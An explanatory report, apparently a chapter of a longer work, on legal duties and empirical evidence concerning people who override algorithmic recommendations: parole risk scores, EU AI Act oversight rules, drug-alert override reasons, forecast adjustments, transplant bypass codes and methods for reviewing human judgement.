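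This duty would rarely apply to a radiologist who rejects an AI flag. Munjaz challenged a general policy, which managers had months to write and defend, whereas the radiologist made a single decision in the middle of the night. Also, the output of a commercial product is not official guidance. But if the government issued guidance under a statute telling hospitals to act on certain AI results, a hospital that adopted a different policy would probably have to justify it in much the same way.

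### New York's parole scores

New York has a rule about departing from the output of a risk-assessment tool. Its parole board decides whether to release people who have served their minimum sentence. Before each interview, the prison department prepares a COMPAS assessment, which draws on a person's criminal and disciplinary record, drug use, family support and readiness for work. The assessment gives a rating, such as low or medium, on each of several scales, such as "history of violence" and "criminal involvement".

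*Parole release decision-making*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires a board that denies release and departs from these scores to specify the scale it is departing from and "provide an individualized reason for such departure." It does not require an explanation for releasing someone with high scores. The duty therefore favors the person in prison, like the imagined rule that would make a bail judge explain every detention. A related rule in the same regulations, *Post-interview requirements and considerations*, requires detailed written reasons within two weeks for any denial, whatever the scores.

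People denied parole can challenge the decision before the board's own appeals unit and then in New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court. In *Green v Towns* (2024), a case in that court, Yvette Green had served about 25 years for the murder of a child in her care. At her parole interview, a commissioner said she was glad to see so many low scores. In its decision, the board acknowledged that Green's scores were low and wrote that it departed from them, "particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", but gave no reason.

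When Green sued, the board argued that it had departed from the scores because of concerns about her judgement and compassion, and because she had singled out one child for abuse. The judge instead found that the board had relied only on the seriousness of the crime, had not specified any scale and had given no individualised reason. The finding about scales seems harsh, since "criminal involvement" is the name of one, but the list came with no explanation. She set aside the denial and ordered a new hearing. If the board refused parole again, it would have to name each scale it departed from and explain why.

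The New York Supreme Court had reached the same result earlier in *Hill v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2020). George Hill had shot and seriously injured a police officer at 19 and had served more than 28 years. His scores were low except for a medium on history of violence. The board called them "mixed" and concluded that he would probably break the law again if released. The judge found no basis for this conclusion in the board's decision, and no individualised reason for departing from the scores.

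By then the board had interviewed Hill again and refused him again, so it argued that the lawsuit was pointless. The judge disagreed, because the same problem could recur every time and never reach a court. She ordered a new interview before different commissioners within 30 days. Green and Hill each waited about 21 months from the denial to the ruling, and each won another hearing rather than release.

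### When a board has departed from a score

COMPAS produces predictions and assessments of need but doesn't recommend releasing anyone, so it isn't always clear whether a parole refusal departs from its output. That question decided *Matter of Foy v New York State Parole Bd* (2024) in New York Supreme Court.

Kenneth Foy had shot and paralysed a woman who refused to speak to him, and had fired at police the next day. In denying him parole, the board wrote that it had weighed his low scores but found his violence more compelling, and that releasing him would trivialise the harm to his victims. Foy argued that refusing someone with such low scores was itself a departure. The judge replied that the board hadn't disagreed with any score. She reasoned that if every such refusal counted as a departure, boards would have to account for each low score whenever they denied parole.

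The boards in these two cases differed in more than their wording. Green's board admitted departing from her scores and lost, while Foy's board said it had weighed his and won, so a board could apparently avoid the duty by never using the word "depart". But the judge in Foy's case also found that the board had genuinely considered his progress in prison, and the judge in Green's case found that her board had not genuinely considered hers.

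Whether a board overrode the tool also depends on why it refused release. Hill's board predicted that he would reoffend, which contradicts a low risk score. Foy's board refused because of what his release would mean for his victims and for respect for the law, which no risk score measures. A board can believe that someone is very unlikely to reoffend and still think release would be wrong. On this reading, only Hill's board overrode the tool's prediction, whatever words the boards used. Other judges may not read the cases this way, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind them.

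The New York State Assembly's bill *A. 2448*, which calls a departure an override, would make the duty harder to avoid. It would require a detailed, individualised statement of reasons that a court could review, and would prevent the board from basing an override solely on information about the original crime. LegiList's *Relates to the use of risk and needs principles in parole decisions* recorded the bill as still in committee in January 2026. A separate proposal to change the parole rules for people who offended as minors, on which the Correctional Association of New York (2025) commented, doesn't list the clause about departures among its changes.

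The three duties compare as follows:

| | US federal sentences | English official guidance | New York parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A sentence above or below the range | A departure from guidance such as the Mental Health Act code | A denial of parole that departs from a score |
| **How specific** | A specific reason, in court and on a form | Cogent reasons, and stronger ones for some treatments | The scale concerned, and a reason individual to the person |
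| **Who reviews it** | A federal appeals court | A court, if someone challenges the departure | The board's appeals unit, then a trial court |
| **If it is missing** | Procedural error, though courts differ over missing paperwork | The departure is unlawful | A new hearing, in the cases of Hill and Green |

In all three, a reviewer looks at the reason only if someone brings a challenge, apart from the copies that go to the Sentencing Commission. Someone who benefits from a departure has no cause to complain. A prosecutor can appeal a lenient federal sentence, but nobody is likely to sue an English hospital for reviewing patients more often than the code requires.

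### What Chinese judges have to explain

In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing any rejection of its recommendation. The newspaper attributed this to the Supreme People's Court, and other outlets have repeated it as an example of a legal duty to justify overrides.

The court's own rules, however, do not require judges to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation. These rules, issued in December 2022 as opinions on the use of AI by courts, apply nationally. They forbid AI to decide cases in place of judges and treat its output as reference material only. Judges may choose whether to use the software, may stop using it at any time, and remain responsible for their decisions.

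A 2020 opinion of the same court does impose a related duty. If a prosecutor or a party relies on one of the court's official "guiding cases", the judgment must state whether it follows that case and why. Software may well have found the case, but the duty arises because a prosecutor or party raised it.

The Supreme People's Court clearly wants AI advice to be optional, but it is unclear whether the law generally requires judges to explain rejecting it. The newspaper may have been describing a feature of some courts' software, which could discourage overrides as much as a legal duty would.

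### Logs and overrides under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has detailed rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include many tools that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits, and AI in some regulated products. The Act's definition of an AI system, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, includes software whose outputs are "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A score like New York's would therefore not be excluded merely because it proposes no action.

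Several of the 2024 text's provisions bear on overrides:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
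- **Article 26** puts the same minimum on the deployer, such as a bank or hospital that uses the system. The deployer must also give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these articles requires a person to record a reason for an override. Article 14 gives a radiologist the power to dismiss a flag without requiring her to explain why, and Article 12 may ensure that the flag itself stays on file. A hospital that did only what these provisions require could widen the gap between its records of the system's recommendations and its records of human reasons. The Act would allow the hospital to add a field for reasons.

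The Act comes closest to requiring a record of human judgement in its rules on identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The logs must show who checked the result, but need not include their reasons. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless two people have separately confirmed it. Kempt and Nagel wanted a second opinion when a doctor disagrees with the machine. Requiring one for agreement makes sense here, because wrongly accepting a match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

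Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of some high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This helps a loan applicant whose loan officer followed a bad score, but it is less clear that it helps an applicant whose loan officer overrode a good score, because the bank could argue that it didn't base its refusal on the output.

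The duties on logging and oversight do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in products covered by Annex I. Shortly before the first deadline, the European Union postponed both dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation explains that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, and gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment entered into force.

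The timetable as of December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, is:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products covered by Annex I |

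By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Software that reads brain scans would probably come under the last date, as part of a medical device. Its manufacturer may also face lighter duties than the 2024 text suggests. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for some products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection, and requires it to specify the details by August 2027. Those articles include the ones on logs and oversight but not Article 26, on deployers, so the hospital's duties could stay the same even if the manufacturer's changed.

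### The score that counted as a decision

EU data protection law already imposes duties on some organisations that rely on scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, with exceptions such as when the person has explicitly consented. Organisations used to be able to answer simply that a human made the final decision.

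The EU's Court of Justice ruled out part of that answer in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

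The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

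This rule requires safeguards for heavy reliance on a score, not for departure from it. Where an exception for contract or consent allows the automated decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court said this information must be an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

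The judgment doesn't require a loan officer to write anything when she overrides a score, but it does make her overrides useful evidence. A lender could cite them to show that its staff don't draw strongly on the score, and they would be more convincing with reasons attached. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes heavy, so a lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of 50 can't be sure whether its reliance counts as heavy.

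### Advice to American doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States. In its 2024 guidance on AI, it says doctors who depart from an AI's recommendation should document why and be prepared to defend the decision if the outcome is poor. They should also be ready to give their rationale when they follow a recommendation, and following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

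Under this guidance, both groups owe reasons, as Jongsma and Sand think they should, but only those who disagree are told to write them down. The radiologist could have met that expectation with a line about the older scan. She might still have worried about how a jury would read it, but a medical disciplinary board could at least compare her note with what she knew at the time.

The federation doesn't license anyone, so its guidance is binding only where a state adopts it, although a board or an expert witness could cite it as a description of good practice. State legislation can bind doctors directly. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they are using it. A radiologist who ignored those duties could face discipline, but neither duty requires radiologists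 to record why they thought the software was wrong.

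## What people enter when asked for a reason

The Federation of State Medical Boards wants doctors to document why they reject an AI's recommendation, but the value of this depends on what they write. Hospitals have collected such reasons since at least 2000, mostly for overrides of pop-up drug warnings.

### From the warning to the archive

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, has a urinary infection. Her doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and the software warns that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The doctor knows this but overrides the warning because the woman is allergic to the usual alternatives and has a clotting test on Thursday that would reveal a problem in time.

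The software requires a reason and displays a list of options. The doctor can promise to monitor the patient or change the dose, say that the patient has taken both drugs together before without trouble, say that no other drug would do, or choose "other". The doctor picks "will monitor as recommended", which is true. Only "other" comes with a free-text box, so the doctor's entry leaves out the allergy and the date of the test.

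The software stores the code in a log of warnings, while the test and the allergy are in the patient's notes. A reviewer who reads only the log learns that the doctor promised to monitor something, but not whether the test took place.

### Four million overrides in Riyadh

In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted the reasons doctors entered for overriding alerts at two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of the 4,446,730 alerts (95.2%). After each override, the doctor had to choose from a menu and then saw a prompt for free text.

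| Entry | Overridden alerts | Share of all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Seven other menu options | 228,032 | 5.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The most common entry only repeated that a physician had overridden the alert. The second most common was a menu option for giving no reason, which doctors could select to meet the requirement to choose a reason.

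A more conscientious doctor could not have given much better reasons from this menu. Apart from "other", its options cover only who looked at the alert or approved the override, not facts about the patient. Doctors also sometimes chose the wrong option. They selected "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those selections were for other kinds of alert.

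In the free-text box, 9,158 of the 13,461 entries (68%) were meaningless characters such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The remaining 4,300 or so amount to about one override in a thousand. Some of these, such as "allowed by doctor", were no more informative than the menu, but one doctor explained that a patient had received all the prescriptions at once because they were struggling with refills that fell due on different days.

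The number of alerts probably explains a lot of this, because few people would write a thoughtful reason for overriding routine alerts several times a day. Orders for hospital inpatients generated more than three alerts per drug. About 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and many of these had innocent causes. For instance, a doctor who wanted to give 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could treat as duplicates.

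The override decisions were generally better than the reasons entered for them. Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 244 (79%) appropriate. This percentage isn't an estimate for all four million, because the sample included similar numbers of most kinds of alert, regardless of how common each was. Overrides of allergy warnings were more worrying. The pharmacists judged 23 of 37 appropriate for known allergies and only 16 of 37 for newly recorded ones. The reasons chosen from the menu would not have helped anyone identify the inappropriate overrides.

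### Promises to monitor

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined overrides at US primary-care practices where doctors might be expected to give better reasons. The practices had spent years removing unimportant warnings about drug interactions, and they had a better menu of reasons, the same one used by the doctor with the warfarin patient. The study took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, 496 in all, so it describes heavy overriders, not typical doctors.

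Reviewers then compared many of the entries with the patients' notes:

| Reason entered | Overrides | What the notes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | Of 121 judged appropriate, 43 included the monitoring |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | Of 35 judged appropriate, 21 included the adjustment or suitable monitoring |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | In 63, the patient had been on the newer drug long enough |
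| Other, with no explanation | 80 | In 70, the notes contained a possible reason |
| Other, with an explanation | 18 | |
| More than one code | 16 | |
| No reasonable alternatives | 2 | |

Doctors wrote an explanation in 18 cases (3.6%), although everyone who chose "other" was supposed to. In most of the 80 blank cases, the record contained a likely reason, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. To reconstruct it, a reviewer would have to read the notes and guess which fact the doctor had in mind.

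"Will monitor" was the most popular code and one of the least reliable. Doctors did the monitoring in only 36% of the cases checked. Some may have forgotten, and others may have chosen the first option that made the warning disappear. Either way, the code made the decision look safer than it was. But because it committed the doctor to an action, a reviewer could check whether the action had happened, which isn't possible with "physician approved override".

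Slight and colleagues judged 158 of the 496 overrides (31.9%) inappropriate because the drugs were too dangerous together. The real number may be higher. Judging from the totals, all overrides coded "already tolerated", "no reasonable alternatives" or "other" appear to have been classed as appropriate at the first screening, whatever the drugs, and then sent on for a check of the notes. If so, an override by a doctor who chose "other" and typed nothing could not have been counted among the 158.

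Results elsewhere vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and for drug interactions alone from 0% to 95%. The hospitals and their software differed, and each study used its own criteria for an appropriate override.

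The most useful codes in the review may be those for faults in the system's information, such as "medication list out of date" or "allergy information inaccurate in patient's records", because someone can then correct the fault. A doctor who chooses "benefit outweighs risk" may be right, but a reviewer can't tell from the code what the benefit was.

Most of these alerts came from fixed rules, so the figures may not apply to machine-learning tools. A rule-based alert identifies a specific problem, such as a combination of two drugs or a dose, and the doctor can respond to it. A machine-learning tool may give only a score, as with the radiologist's 81%, which makes it less clear what a reason for disagreeing should address. Such a tool may also interrupt people less often, which would give them more time to write. But radiologists given the menu used in Riyadh would probably enter similar answers.

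### Asking forecasters for a reason

Requiring a reason can be worthwhile even if nobody reads it, because having to give one may stop people from making changes they can't justify. The best evidence for this comes from business forecasting, where software predicts sales and a planner can change the figure. A forecast is a prediction rather than a recommendation, but changing it raises much the same problem as an override.

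Earlier research had found that people make unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts and ignore forecasts that would be a good starting point. Paul Goodwin tested three remedies in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). The first kept the statistical forecast unless the participant explicitly asked to change it, the second required participants to record a reason for the change, and the third asked for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast. Requiring an explicit request or a recorded reason led people to use the forecasts better and made the results more accurate. Asking for the size of the adjustment worked less well.

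Since an explicit request helped without any explanation, part of the benefit of requiring a reason may come from the extra step itself. If so, even a meaningless entry could do some good, provided it took enough effort to discourage pointless changes, but in Riyadh it took only a click.

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted 75% of forecasts on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change "takes some nerve", since senior managers may notice if it goes wrong, so people make one only when they have good information. Changing 600 units to 610 takes no nerve, but a planner might not bother if they had to write a sentence explaining the change.

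The same effort can also stop people from making good changes. Suppose planners consider 100 changes. Sixty are weak, and each makes the forecast worse by 1 point on average. Forty are sound, and each improves it by 3 points. If the planners make all of them, the net gain is 120 − 60 = 60 points. Now the company requires a written reason:

| Changes the requirement prevents | Net gain |
|---|---|
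| None | 120 − 60 = 60 |
| 40 weak, 5 sound | 105 − 20 = 85 |
| 40 weak, 20 sound | 60 − 20 = 40 |

If the requirement prevents 40 weak changes, it is worth having as long as it prevents no more than 13 sound ones. In a hospital, where a single sound override may save a life, the limit could be much lower.

People give up on overriding a recommendation when giving a reason seems like too much trouble, whether or not the override is right. A busy doctor with an excellent reason may give up, while a confident doctor with a bad reason writes it down.

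Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters had a ready explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. For example, they said that sales had risen because customers were stocking up before a price increase, and that sales hadn't risen before the previous year's increase because interest rates were high. A form that asks for a reason will collect explanations like these, and only later sales can show which had any merit.

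Many companies may not even record the reasons people give. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did it effectively. Those four were not a representative sample, so the survey answers could be accurate, but a company that says it records reasons may have only a rarely used comment box.

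A newer idea is to have software make and document the adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that revises a statistical forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. That should leave a much better record than a planner's unexplained change. But the agent can use only information that reaches it, so a planner who hears about a strike over the phone still has to write it down.

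### Skipping a patient on the transplant list

In US organ transplantation, reasons for departing from a computer's ranking get much closer scrutiny. When someone donates an organ after death, a computer produces a "match run", which HHS, the federal health department, describes as a ranking of patients by medical urgency, distance and other rules. One of 55 regional organ procurement organisations then offers the organ to patients in that order. If the organisation skips a patient, it enters a bypass code giving the reason.

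The ranking is binding, which makes skipping a patient different from a radiologist's override. According to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a page from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, these departures generally violate its policies. Five codes identify them:

- **861:** operational reasons at the procurement organisation
- **862:** donor medical urgency
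- **863:** no offer made because of an attempt at expedited placement
- **887:** not offered, expedited placement
- **799:** other (specify)

"Expedited placement" means finding a recipient quickly for an organ that might otherwise go to waste. The practice has become common. Procurement organisations skipped patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the transplant network, gives later figures in its *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*. From December 2024 to November 2025, the median organisation allocated 15.5% of its organs and 18.5% of its kidneys out of sequence. A median across organisations can't be compared directly with a national share, so these figures aren't evidence of a fall.

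A code such as 863 implies that the organ was hard to place, which can be checked against the rest of the record. The claim is believable if doctors have already declined the kidney for hundreds of patients. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that the median point at which organisations left the ranking fell from position 393 to position 28. Many apparently left it before they knew the kidney would be hard to place. Some may have had good grounds to expect refusals, but the code doesn't record those grounds.

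Organisations sometimes describe the real reason in a comment instead of choosing the code for it. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* examined kidney transplants for which organisations had entered one of two "other, specify" codes, 799 or 898, with a comment that clearly described an out-of-sequence allocation. There were 122 such transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, or 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2023. Five organisations accounted for 66% of the 2023 cases. A count based only on the explicit codes would have missed all of them. The free text here was more informative than the code, unlike in Riyadh, where it was mostly junk.

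A broad code can hide the actual reason as much as a wrong code can. *Analysis of outcomes and reasons for refusing organs*, a Brazilian study, found that transplant teams had refused 59% of the organs offered because of "donor conditions". This might mean a severe infection or unstable blood pressure, and the researchers could not find out which.

Information also disappears after someone has entered it. In a December letter, HRSA (2025) reported that when a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup, the procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to "no". The final data keep only the latest response, so they show a refusal that never took place and no sign that the hospital changed its mind. HRSA found other suspicious changes in the raw data, including "yes" and "no" answers that later became "bypass".

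Even a precise reason is no use if nobody can verify it. A proposed policy would have let organisations treat any kidney as hard to place once it had spent more than six hours on ice. A summary of an OPTN kidney committee meeting (2025) records the objection that nobody could audit this, because the time stamps were "a moving target" and the system couldn't show how long a kidney had been on ice when someone first offered it out of sequence.

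The network and HRSA have been working on these problems since August 2024. In March 2025 the network proposed auditing how organisations use the codes and then revising them (OPTN, 2025). It also plans to require a documented justification for every "other, specify" entry. HRSA now sends the network monthly reports of each organisation's results. In January 2026 the network's board discussed a draft rule that would require every offer to be electronic, time-stamped, auditable and tied to a particular patient. In August the rule was still on the board's agenda, awaiting a vote on releasing it for public comment in September (OPTN, 2026).

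Early data show fewer out-of-sequence allocations since 2025, and OPTN's summary of its April 2026 board meeting suggests that closer oversight has changed behaviour. It probably has, but the official count is based on the codes that organisations enter, so it would also fall if they skipped as many patients as before but recorded more of them as refusals, or used code 898, which isn't on the published list. The planned electronic record of offers should make it easier to tell whether they are skipping fewer patients.

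### Writing something a reviewer can use

The doctor with the warfarin patient could have typed "Allergic to usual alternatives, clotting test Thursday" in a few seconds. "Benefit outweighs risk" would have been quicker and perhaps safer in a dispute, because nobody could prove it false. But it would fit any patient given two drugs that interact, so a defensive entry like this shows little more than that the doctor saw the warning.

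The allergy is a fact about this patient that a colleague can confirm in the notes. If someone recorded it by mistake ten years ago, the colleague can correct it before the next infection. That the test will happen on Thursday is a prediction, and it may not happen. In the US study, most promises to monitor were not kept.

Someone who can't describe what they noticed can still make a prediction. The radiologist who thought the spot looked like calcium might have been unable to explain why, but she could have written "expect no change on a repeat scan". One such prediction proves little, but a hospital that kept them could eventually learn how accurate her judgment was.

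Somebody also has to read the entry and act on it. If a pharmacist gets a list of promised tests and sees that a patient has missed one, a phone call may prevent a bleed. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that companies review the reasons for large forecasting errors to improve later forecasts, not to assign blame. People who expect blame will presumably go back to entering stock reasons such as "benefit outweighs risk".

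The doctor in Riyadh who wrote about the mismatched refills had identified a problem that a pharmacist could fix by lining up the refill dates. If nobody read the note, the patient's next refills may well have set off the same alerts, and the doctor would have had little reason to type more than "S" in response.

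## How organisations can review and weigh human judgement

Even a useful note about an override covers only one decision, and its author usually writes it after seeing the recommendation. An organisation that wants to know how good its staff's judgement is, and how much weight to give it, needs other evidence. It can collect that evidence in several ways:

| Method | What goes on file | Who reviews it |
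|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The person's own estimate, the recommendation and the final decision | A colleague or investigator, if someone questions the decision |
| Balanced review | A verdict on a sample of decisions, including those that followed the recommendation | A colleague who doesn't know which ones were overrides |
| Track record | Each override and how it turned out | An analyst |
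| Combined estimate | The person's estimate, the software's estimate and the weight of each | Whoever maintains the software |
| Confidential reports | An account of a mistake or near miss, without names | A safety team with no power to punish |

### Recording a judgement before the recommendation

Suppose the radiologist who missed the bleed had been required to estimate the chance of bleeding before the software showed its flag. At 02:27 she enters 15%. The flag appears, she phones the ward about the older scan, and at 02:31 she reports the new scan as normal. An investigator could then see that she had thought a bleed unlikely before she knew the software's result. If she had entered 60% and still reported the scan as normal, the investigator would know that something had changed her mind and could ask what it was.

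The estimate is just as useful when a radiologist follows the AI's recommendation. If she puts the chance of a bleed at 15%, then sees the AI's flag and reports a bleed, the file shows that the AI probably persuaded her. Without the estimate, she might appear to have spotted the bleed herself. Committing to an estimate first also stops physicians from working backwards from the AI's answer, which Kempt and Nagel feared they would do. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

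It is less clear that this makes decisions more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. They used a slider to give the probability that a patient had a particular condition. They always saw the X-ray, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions or both. In one version of the experiment, they assessed 50 patients without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

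The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, not with a confirmed diagnosis. The AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate. A hospital could therefore ask radiologists for their own estimates first and show the AI's prediction only to those who were unsure, although the experiment didn't test that rule.

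The study also did not set out to compare entering a judgement first with seeing the AI's prediction immediately. The case for recording judgements first is therefore stronger for preserving evidence than for improving diagnoses.

The extra time depends on what the hospital asks for. If marking a probability takes five seconds, a radiologist who reports 1,000 X-rays a week will spend an extra 83 minutes on it. A complete second reading takes far longer, and the AI may not save enough time to make up for it, because Agarwal and colleagues found that readings took about as long with the AI as without it. They paid teleradiology companies $7.50 to $13.00 per reading, so 1,000 extra readings a week would cost $7,500 to $13,000.

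A person who has committed to an estimate may feel obliged to defend it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps only if people don't feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A hospital would have to make clear to radiologists that changing their minds is normal, and watch for any who enter 50% every time to be safe. The method doesn't suit software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, because the radiologist can guess from a scan's position whether the software flagged it.

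### Reviewing followed recommendations as well

Suppose a hospital's software makes 1,000 recommendations a month. Staff override 50 of them and follow the other 950. A senior radiologist reviews every override and a random sample of 50 followed recommendations:

| | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overridden** | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| **Followed** | 950 | 50 | 2 | 38 |

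Overrides were wrong five times as often as followed recommendations, but followed recommendations account for an estimated 38 of the 48 errors. A hospital that reviewed only overrides would have found the other ten and concluded that its staff should override less. The estimate of 38 is rough, because two errors in a sample of 50 are compatible with anything from about five to 130 errors among the 950 followed recommendations. A larger sample would narrow that range.

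In this example, an override is still 19 times as likely to be reviewed as a followed recommendation, so following the software may feel safer. Reviewing a tenth of each would remove that difference, but the radiologist would see only five overrides a month and learn much less about them. The hospital could compromise by reviewing most overrides while regularly requiring everyone to explain some decisions that matched the software.

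Evidence that balanced review changes behaviour is hard to find. The nearest support comes from guidance that US bank regulators first issued in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge its output when it benefits them. A loan officer with a sales target, for example, will probably question a refusal more readily than an approval. The guidance also warns banks not to rely too heavily on agreement between a model and the benchmark used to check it, because both can be wrong.

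Knowing how a case turned out makes reviewers harsher, so the senior radiologist should see the original scan without the outcome, the software's flag or the first radiologist's report. This may not take long in radiology, although reading a scan from scratch is slower than the discrepancy checks described earlier.

A senior radiologist reviewing a case blind wouldn't know about, for example, a phone call to the ward that led a colleague to override the algorithm, and might mark a well-founded override as an error. Showing the reviewer the file only after they have recorded a first opinion would help, provided the file contains the reason for the override.

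### Scoring overrides over time

Business forecasting is a good place to try scoring people's changes to software forecasts, because organisations can later compare both versions with actual sales. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, software predicts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and the company sells 580, so the planner's change increases the error from 20 units to 70.

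*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared forecasts with sales at the four companies described earlier. At three of them, the staff's changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it, and planners more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism.

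According to Fildes and Goodwin, planners' changes to forecasts at the three companies lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points, but more than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. If the planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, the improvement would have been over 20 points. The companies could use that result without ranking individual planners, by asking for better evidence before anyone raised a forecast.

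The fourth company, a retailer, shows how a score can mislead. Its staff's increases to the forecasts seemed to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely sales. Similarly, a doctor may be right to admit patients with a small risk of a fatal bleed, even though most of them will turn out not to have one. An organisation therefore has to decide what counts as success before it scores people's decisions.

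The forecasting data are also unusually plentiful. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, list 66,068 forecasts from the same companies. Staff changed only 19% of them, because most came from the retailer, which changed few. That is still about 12,500 changes, far more than one radiologist will make in a career. (The 75% average that Fildes and Goodwin give seems to describe the other three companies, which changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts.)

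### How many overrides it takes to judge someone

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a radiologist's overrides are right more often than a coin toss. If her true success rate is p, the number of overrides it needs is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference in either direction, when none exists, to 5%. The 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. If the true success rate is 60%, the expression in square brackets is about 13.92, so the hospital needs 194 overrides.

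| True success rate | Overrides needed | Time needed at 20 overrides a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 39 years |
| 60% | 194 | Nearly 10 years |
| 70% | 47 | More than 2 years |
| 80% | 20 | 1 year |

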